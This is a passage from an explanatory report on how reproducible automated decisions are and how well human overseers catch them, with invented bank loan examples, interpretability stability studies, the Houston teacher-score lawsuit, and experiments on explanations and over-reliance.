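Much of the variation starts in training. A network begins with random weights and is usually trained on cases in random order. The computer generates the random numbers for both from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many different sets of weights can fit the training cases about equally well, and the seed influences which set the network ends up with. The bank's formula hardly depends on the seed, because logistic regression normally has a single best fit to a given set of loans.

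If the bank records the seed, it can rebuild its network and reproduce its decisions. But if seed 7 gives a network that refuses the applicant and seed 8 gives an equally accurate network that approves the loan, the refusal depends on the seed, and the bank had no reason to choose 7 over 8.

Even with the same seed, rounding can make results differ. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in neural networks, split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can differ between chips or runs. Albertoni and colleagues report that results are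 not guaranteed to be identical on GPUs of different designs, and that even configuring the same software differently can change them.

Real computers keep many more digits than four, so when a finished model scores a case, the difference is usually too small to change the decision unless the score is almost exactly on the threshold. Small differences matter more in training, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, and a tiny early difference can grow until the two networks decide some cases differently.

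Language model output usually varies by design. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. Suppose a bank asks a model for a one-word decision, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4. Two runs on the same application will agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The bank can set the software to always take the most probable word, which makes the answer "refuse" on almost every run, though rounding can still reverse a near tie. This setting also hides from the overseer how close the model was to giving the opposite answer.

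### Two accurate models and one applicant

Suppose the bank's analysts find a rival to the original formula:

z = −3.1 + 0.02D + 0.9M − 0.01J

On old loans with known outcomes, the two formulas make exactly the same number of correct decisions. The rival gives less weight to debt and more to missed payments. For the refused applicant, they compare as follows:

| | Original formula | Rival formula |
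|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.00 | −3.10 |
| Debt ratio (45) | +1.35 | +0.90 |
| Missed payments (1) | +0.70 | +0.90 |
| Months in job (40) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| z | −1.35 | −1.70 |
| Probability of default | 0.206 | 0.154 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.20 | Refuse | Lend |

The rival model also leads to refusals where the original leads to approvals. For example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 10 percent, two missed payments and 20 months in the job gets 0.182 from the original and 0.214 from the rival. When equally accurate models lead to different decisions in individual cases, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

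The two formulas are equally accurate on old loans, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either for these applicants. Whenever they disagree about an old loan, exactly one is right, so each must be right in half of the disagreements. If each is wrong on 150 of 1,000 old loans and they disagree on 60, each is right on 30 of those 60. With the same number of errors, they could disagree on as many as 300 loans.

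The bank might have other reasons for choosing between the formulas. Its threshold assumes that a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, so the rival formula is worse for the bank if more of its mistakes are loans that go bad. The bank might also prefer the formula that works better for applicants with high debts. An explanation of the score contains neither of these reasons.

Under the original formula, a faithful explanation is that the bank would have lent to this applicant at a debt ratio of 43 percent, while under the rival formula it is that the bank would lend at any ratio up to 60 percent. The bank used the original formula, so it should give the applicant the first explanation, which probably meets the EU Court's demand for the procedure "actually applied". But that explanation accounts for the refusal only if one accepts the formula. An applicant who reads that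 a ratio of 45 percent was too high may take this for a fact about lending risk, when 45 percent is acceptable under an equally accurate formula.

The disagreement is useful to an overseer. The bank could run both formulas on every application and send the split decisions to an officer, who would know that the old loans don't determine the right decision in these cases. Reviewing only scores near the threshold would miss some of them. With a debt ratio of 60 percent and the other facts unchanged, the original formula gives 0.289, which looks like a clear refusal, while the rival gives 0.198, which leads to a loan. The bank could instead average the two probabilities, which would give the refused applicant a score of 0.180 and a loan. Averaging produces one repeatable answer, but that answer depends on which formulas the analysts happened to include.

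### How stable explanations are

LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanation of a decision can change even when the model stays the same. A bank can fix the random seed to get the same explanation each time, but that also repeats the same sampling error. Taking more samples is better because it reduces the error.

Explanations change more when someone retrains the model. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested this on tables of data from fields such as cancer research, crime statistics and spam filtering. They split each data set at random into training and test cases, trained the models, and ranked the inputs by their importance to the model as a whole. They did this 100 times and measured how similar the top of the ranking was across the repeats.

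One of their measures, average overlap, compares the top item of two lists, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and averages the share of items in common at each step. If one list is "debt, missed payments, job" and the other is "missed payments, debt, job", the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the average overlap is 0.67. A score of 1 means the order is the same every time.

The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. On a data set from DNA sequencing, one method scored over 0.9 for stability and all the others scored below 0.3. That method used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much worse the predictions became. But no method was the most stable on every data set. More accurate models did not tend to have more stable rankings, and on several data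 sets, models with similar accuracy had very different stability.

Gan and colleagues also found that random forests sometimes gave more stable rankings than simple models did. This complicates the case for readable models, because fitting one to a different sample of past loans may produce a formula that leads to different reasons for decisions.

Gan and colleagues trained a new model in every repeat, so their scores reflect changes in the model as well as changes in the explanation. A faithful explanation should change when the model does. These results therefore give little reason to doubt a loan officer who explains January's refusal with January's archived formula. They are a much bigger problem for someone who treats a ranking as a finding about the world, such as that debt is the main reason people default. Such a finding should hold in a new sample of borrowers, but many of these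 rankings changed when the model was trained on a new sample.

### Whether findings inside networks recur

Researchers who study the insides of language models also face the question of whether their tools give reproducible results. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of these on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Only 42 percent of the features had a close match in the other list. For a much larger list of features from the bigger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

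Many of the unmatched features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other list responded to something unrelated. An overseer who saw only one list could easily think it covered everything the model represents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the model's internal values rather than a complete list of the features it "truly" uses.

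Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average may be higher partly because their list of 16,384 features was shorter, since Paulo and Belrose had found that longer lists overlap less.

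The features that failed to recur also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and found that this did much less damage to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal values than removing the stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. An auditor should therefore be slow to build a safety check on one named feature without finding it again in other runs.

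Another kind of finding is a circuit, the small set of connections in a model that does a particular job. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in three small language models, using three simple tasks such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. They repeated the search 100 times, each time redrawing the example prompts at random. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

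Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one comparison, a circuit of 28 connections and another of 10 had only three in common, yet each matched the full model's answers on roughly four-fifths of the prompts. Ashby's problem that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour therefore also applies within the network, since two circuits can pass the same test but identify different parts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

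Some of this variation may come from the model rather than from error in the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a search method that substantially reduces the changes caused by redrawing the prompts. It attributes the changes caused by rewording to the model's tendency to use different circuits for differently worded prompts. If so, two different circuits can both be correct, but neither explains how the model does the task in general. That limits what an overseer could conclude from a few prompts.

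All of these studies kept the language model fixed and varied the tool or the prompts. If the developer retrains the model, the parts may end up in different places. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists when the model is trained with another random seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, checked a simple case with nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. He looked for attention heads (components that pass information between words) that attend to the previous word or word fragment.

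These heads appeared at about the same point in training in every model, after roughly two billion words and word fragments. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they appeared in the third layer with some random seeds and in the fourth with others. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention, not what they contributed to the model's answers. Even so, a monitoring tool attached to one place in a model could be in the wrong place after retraining, and someone would have to check its placement again.

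### The Houston teachers' scores

A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, shows what people lose when they can't recompute a score. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical system run by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test results of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. For several years this part of the appraisal counted for half of a teacher's overall rating, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

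The teachers' union and individual teachers sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone to do so. It conceded that any teacher who tried to replicate a score from the available information would necessarily fail. The teachers' expert also failed to replicate the scores, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

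The district replied that the Constitution does not require scores to be replicable "down to the last decimal point". According to the passages quoted in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017), on Diane Ravitch's blog, the court answered that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating, because −2.00 counted as "below" average and −2.01 as "well below". A reproduced score therefore has to differ from the original by less than the original's distance from the nearest threshold. For the refused loan applicant, reproducing 0.206 to within 0.01 would not be enough, because 0.199 would mean a loan.

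Replication would have let the teachers find errors without understanding the system. Suppose the software had mistakenly dropped the five most improved students from a teacher's class. An explanation generated from the same run might correctly report that the class's low growth had pulled the score down, without revealing the omission. A separate calculation from the original test records would give a different score, showing that one of the two was wrong. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the judge compared the teachers' situation to that of air-traffic controllers who could not have their laboratory samples retested because the samples had been destroyed.

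An explanation that listed every student and test result might also have exposed the missing five, just as the table of contributions exposed the clerk's mistake at the bank. It would have helped the teacher less in finding a fault in the code, or wrong data about students elsewhere in the state, whom the teacher had never met but whose results affected the comparison. The scores were so interdependent that correcting one teacher's could change every other teacher's, and the district told teachers it would not promptly recalculate a score even after someone found a mistake in it.

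In a footnote, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had used the right data and calculated the score correctly. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question. A teacher who reproduced the score of −2.01 exactly would confirm the arithmetic but would not learn whether test growth is a fair way to judge teachers.

The court allowed the teachers' claim that they had no fair chance to contest their scores to go to trial, but did not finally decide whether the system was unconstitutional. The two sides settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the union's statement, *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or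 challenge them. A supplier might have met much of that condition by letting teachers recompute their scores, even if nobody could understand the model, but the union said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

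## What explanations do to the judgement of human overseers

Houston's school district did not check its teachers' scores, but most rules on automated decisions require a person to review a model's output before it takes effect. Experiments can test whether explanations help that person, but researchers have to count both how often the overseer catches a wrong output and how often they overturn a right one.

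### Caught errors and spoiled decisions

Suppose the invented bank's model makes 1,000 lending decisions, 100 of them wrong. An officer who reviews them all catches 40 of the errors but also overturns 5 percent of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45. That leaves 900 − 45 + 40 = 895 correct decisions, five fewer than if nobody had reviewed them. The bank then adds an explanation to every file. Now the officer catches 30 errors but overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions, which is 18, leaving 900 − 18 + 30 = 912 correct decisions.

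| | No review | Review without explanations | Review with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct decisions overturned, out of 900 | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Times the officer agrees with the model | – | 915 | 952 |
| Correct decisions at the end | 900 | 895 | 912 |

Accuracy rose even though the officer caught fewer of the model's errors. The officer accepted 70 percent of the wrong outputs, up from 60 percent (over-reliance), and rejected 2 percent of the correct ones, down from 5 percent (under-reliance). The officer may have learned nothing from the explanations, because becoming more reluctant to overrule the model would produce the same pattern.

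Whether the bank is better off with explanations depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With explanations, the officer misses ten more of the model's errors but wrongly overturns 27 fewer of its correct decisions. If a missed error does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision, the explanations make things worse. In a hospital, where the two mistakes may be a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan, the ratio could easily be higher.

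Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where people and the system together outperform either alone. In the example, the officer with explanations raises the total above the model's 900 but lets more errors through, which shows that a team can move towards synergy while getting worse at detecting errors.

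Asking overseers how much they trust a system can't replace measuring how well they judge its outputs. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both how well people recover from a system's errors and how confident they feel. It also presents the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, because when people see both at once, researchers may credit the explanation with help that came from the prediction.

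### Early experiments with readable models and added reasons

Rudin's case for readable models depends on people making good use of what they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, 998 of the 1,250 participants had a model. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The predictions were the same in almost every case, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

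People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box followed theirs, although most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

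The likely reason is that people who were busy with the weights did not look closely at the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the weights did not appear. In the fourth, seeing the weights made no significant difference among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

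The participants were laypeople working with one simple kind of model, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. The researchers had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. A readable model therefore helped someone examining the model as a whole, even though it hindered people judging a single case.

Other early studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 percent.

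Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the confidence score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks.

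The totals were similar, but explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects. It made people more accurate when the AI was right, and less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, people did about 5 percent better on the AI's errors with explanations, perhaps because most of them could see those errors for themselves. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones a person had chosen made no significant difference to accuracy on the reviews, so better explanations did not obviously solve the problem.

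### Why mazes gave a different answer

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* with mazes, the kind of task that Fok and Weld use to argue for explanations that people can verify. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone. For half of the participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

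In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but made no difference in small and medium-sized ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between effort and reward. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking the highlighted path, so the path saves almost no effort. In a large maze, following the path is far easier than searching for the way out.

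Their later studies, which brought the number of participants to 731, support this account. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easy to follow, such as a highlighted path rather than a written list of turns ("left, up, right"). It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. People were willing to check the AI if checking was easy enough or the answer mattered enough to them.

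In the maze experiments, any path to a wrong exit had to cross a wall, so people could detect a wrong answer by checking the path. Many real decisions offer no such check. At the bank, the list of contributions can help an officer find an error in a record, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is wrong.

### What newer studies find

Experiments with language models have multiplied since then. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. To compare unlike tasks, the analysis divides each difference in performance by the typical spread between individual scores. On this scale, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, or about half the typical spread. In the experiments that also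 tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

Studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than studies in which it did not, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.002). This is the broadest recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it cannot show that they caused the gains. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations could also produce a gain over people alone merely by persuading them to follow an AI that was better than they were.

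A better test compares AI output accompanied by explanations with AI output alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies that made this comparison and found no significant difference in performance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* says that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance and four reported no change. However, one of its examples is a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent when clinicians got AI help that included explanations, and that figure doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the rest of the help.

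A randomised experiment published in April 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues), did separate the two. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

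Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. The smaller difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also improved its answers, from 15 correct cases out of 20 to 16, so some of the benefit came from better advice. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that allowed for this. But when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. They point out that this also removed cases in which the AI's help mattered most.

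Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their counts give little support for that:

| Advice from GPT-4 | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges separate cases with a correct explanation from cases with an incorrect one.) Compared with a bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more likely to accept good advice but no more likely to reject bad advice. This resembles the invented bank example, where accuracy rose because the officer overturned fewer correct decisions. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained a mistake, radiologists still followed the advice 94 percent of the time. They may have recognised the right answer themselves,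 in which case they were not relying on the reasoning.

Physicians shown the list of five diagnoses did much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. This matters for oversight because listing alternatives seems like a natural way to keep people from fixating on one answer.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, also gives little reason to expect written reasoning to offset the effect of bad advice. It found that lists of diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers from the models sharply reduced this benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

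The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a clearer success in a study that deliberately varied whether the advice to clinicians was correct. Explanations improved a combined score for accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. So explanations can improve judgement, but the recent evidence that they help people follow good advice is stronger than the evidence that they help people catch errors. Most of the recent evidence also comes from written cases or simulations, and an overseer's vigilance may well change over months of real work.

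### Checking, expertise and time

The maze experiments suggest a reason for the mixed results, and other work is consistent with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to check independently. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers. When given links to sources instead, people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. A link lets the reader check the answer against something outside the model, whereas an explanation from the same model may repeat its mistake.

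Errors in different parts of an explanation can also reinforce one another. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research in which a wrong picture and a wrong text together doubly misled people, but people were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. At the bank, this would favour showing the officer the applicant's original documents beside the explanation, so that any conflict is easy to see.

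Expertise gives people only limited protection against wrong suggestions from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment tested suggestions rather than explanations, and its error rate was high, but it shows how strong an influence an explanation would have to counteract.

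Experts' knowledge helps them resist bad advice, but it can also leave them with less to gain from good advice, as in the study of blood diseases. An average over novices and specialists can therefore hide the fact that one group benefits greatly and the other not at all. According to research described in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations can help less experienced staff make sense of ambiguous cases, but they take effort to read and may confirm what a clinician already believes.

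The review of healthcare studies found over-reliance particularly where explanations were very reassuring or people were under time pressure. If the bank's officer has a 40-hour week for the 1,000 files, each gets 2.4 minutes. Checking a payment record against the original might take five minutes, so even an officer who did nothing else could check only 480 files. An explanation that identifies 100 records for the officer to check would be more useful than one that makes all 1,000 decisions sound reasonable.

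Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common. The answer depends partly on the system's accuracy and on what researchers count. In the invented case without explanations, the officer wrongly accepts 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns only 5 percent of the correct decisions. But correct decisions are nine times as numerous, so the officer accepts 60 errors and overturns 45 correct decisions. With a more accurate model, under-reliance could easily do more damage in total.

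### Making people think first

If people read explanations too passively, designers can use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. For example, the software can make the user wait before seeing the AI's explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise, these devices reduced over-reliance on wrong predictions but also made people rely less on correct ones, so there was no overall benefit. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any bank that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer.

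Suppose a forced pause raises the number of errors the bank's officer catches from 40 to 55, but makes the officer suspicious enough to overturn 8 percent of correct decisions, or 72. The bank then ends up with 883 correct decisions, down from 895. It might still want the pause if missed errors are very harmful, even though the pause would spoil some correct decisions and take up the officer's time.

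Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two designs that are more selective. One asks people for their own estimate before showing them the model's details. The harm from visible weights did not appear in the experiment that used this order. The other design warns people when a case is unusual. Warnings take less time because they interrupt the overseer only on some files, but they work only when the software can detect that a case is unusual. The missed payment that the clerk copied would probably not trigger a warning, since plenty of applicants have missed one payment.

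Bansal and colleagues tried adjusting the explanation to the AI's confidence. Their system explained only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident, and also explained the next most likely answer when it was unsure. People became less inclined to agree with the answers the AI was unsure of, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who rejects an answer still has to find the right one, which is simple when the only choices are to lend or refuse, but hard when a radiologist has to name a different disease.

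### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's central charge, that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green considers the policies worse than ineffective, because agencies can cite the human reviewer as a safeguard when they adopt a flawed algorithm, then avoid responsibility for the harm by blaming the reviewer.

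A hypothetical system called DocBot, from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, helps show why it is so hard to know when to overrule a machine. DocBot diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, and the doctors who review its work manage 80 percent on their own. Suppose each diagnosis is a simple yes or no, and a doctor's mistakes are independent of DocBot's. Out of 100 patients, the two will disagree about 26, with DocBot right about 18 and the doctor right about 8. A doctor who overrules DocBot at every disagreement reduces the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 80. To do better than DocBot, the doctor has to pick out those 8 cases from the 26, and has no obvious way to do it.

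An explanation helps this doctor only if it looks different in the 8 cases than in the other 18. The evidence that explanations do this is mixed, which supports Green, as does the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people working with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone. According to In-Mind, people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, even if the human's role is only symbolic. A reviewer who catches few errors can therefore still increase public trust in the system, as Green fears.

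The argument is less convincing as a claim about all oversight. Averages across hundreds of experiments include many tasks in which people had little information that the AI lacked. An officer who can telephone the applicant's employer has access to more information than a participant looking at a screen. Some of the failures Green describes also resulted from working conditions, as in Poland, where managers forbade advisers to override the algorithm. An agency can change those conditions, but having a policy of "human oversight" doesn't establish that it has.

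### Training, interfaces and the overseer's job

Several researchers have responded to Green by trying to design oversight work that people can do. Gaube and colleagues propose that one person correct individual outputs as they appear, another look for patterns over weeks and get the system retrained, and a third enforce legal and contractual duties. An officer at the bank could not tell from any single file that the model wrongly refuses people who have just changed jobs, but an analyst with a year of results might see it quickly. The proposal would still have to be tested.

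Training is often suggested, and there are signs that it helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone, and notes that the benefits may be greater when physicians are trained to use AI. General warnings about automation bias are probably not enough. An officer needs to know which mistakes the particular model tends to make, much as the price estimators needed to know that their model overvalued bathrooms.

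A capable overseer can also fail because of the task itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

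Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, meaningful work, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight software. The workshops can't show that such software would help people catch more errors. But they identify a problem that a better explanation won't solve: reading hundreds of mostly correct outputs is dull, and people stop doing it carefully.

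Pay and targets matter for the same reason. In the maze experiments, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more. A bank that rewards officers for the number of files they close gives them a reason to accept whatever the model recommends. It could instead reserve time for checking and give credit for well-founded overrides, even when they slow the queue down.

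In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommend evaluating oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs, and improving the arrangements step by step. The bank can't easily do this in live work, because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But it could add test files to the officer's queue, some with planted mistakes, such as a missed payment copied from another customer, and others whose correct answers it already knows. Running the test with and without explanations would show whether explanations help its officers catch more mistakes.

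## Reasons and stated assumptions for decisions that are accepted

A bank can plant mistakes in the model's outputs to test how well its officers check them. Ordinary files are less useful for this, because organisations often ask for a written reason only when an officer disagrees with the system.

People can accept a decision in two ways. An officer accepts an output by adopting it, and an applicant accepts a decision by not challenging it, as most people do when they get what they asked for. Suppose the invented bank makes officers write a reason whenever they overrule the model, and sends a reason to every refused applicant, as the law broadly requires:

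| | Applicant gets the loan | Applicant is refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer agrees with the model** | No reason | Reason for the applicant |
| **Officer overrules the model** | Reason in the file | Reason in the file and for the applicant |

If officers usually agree with the model and most applicants get their loans, most of the bank's decisions have no recorded reason at all.

### Overruling with a reason, agreeing without one

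The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and EU citizens' right to stay. The group fears that officials with targets and a backlog will approve recommendations because it is less work.

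IPIC does not seem to be a learned model. In a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office describes it as part of a programme of "business rules", which include or exclude cases on certain conditions and then suggest an action to consider. Officials would therefore have the same incentive to agree even if they could read every rule. Judging whether they give in to it requires knowing how often they reject recommendations and how often they should. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying how often people override AI systems and how often they go along with them, which would supply the first figure.

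Kentucky has such figures for bail, and its judges overrode recommendations freely. From March 2011, the state used a checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24. Officials told the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could override this by giving a reason, which in practice meant saying a few words such as "flight risk" (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

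The statute itself requires written reasons only in narrower circumstances. Under the current text on FindLaw, a defendant who cannot pay bail earns a credit of $100 for each day in jail, and a judge who denies release under this scheme must give reasons in a written order. The same reform requires a written order whenever the court denies release on certain drug charges (Justia, 2011). Neither provision requires a judge to give reasons for granting release.

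Before the reform, judges released people without money bail in 32 percent of cases. Albright estimates that the reform raised such decisions by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants. This implies that judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of these defendants who got out of jail rose by only four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The two findings are compatible because some defendants would have paid bail and got out anyway. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

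Having to give a reason does not always make people defer to a system. A judge can easily reject a recommendation to release someone by saying "flight risk" on the telephone, while accepting it can end the judge's career if the person then commits a crime. An immigration official may have to write more to reject a recommendation and has less to fear from accepting it.

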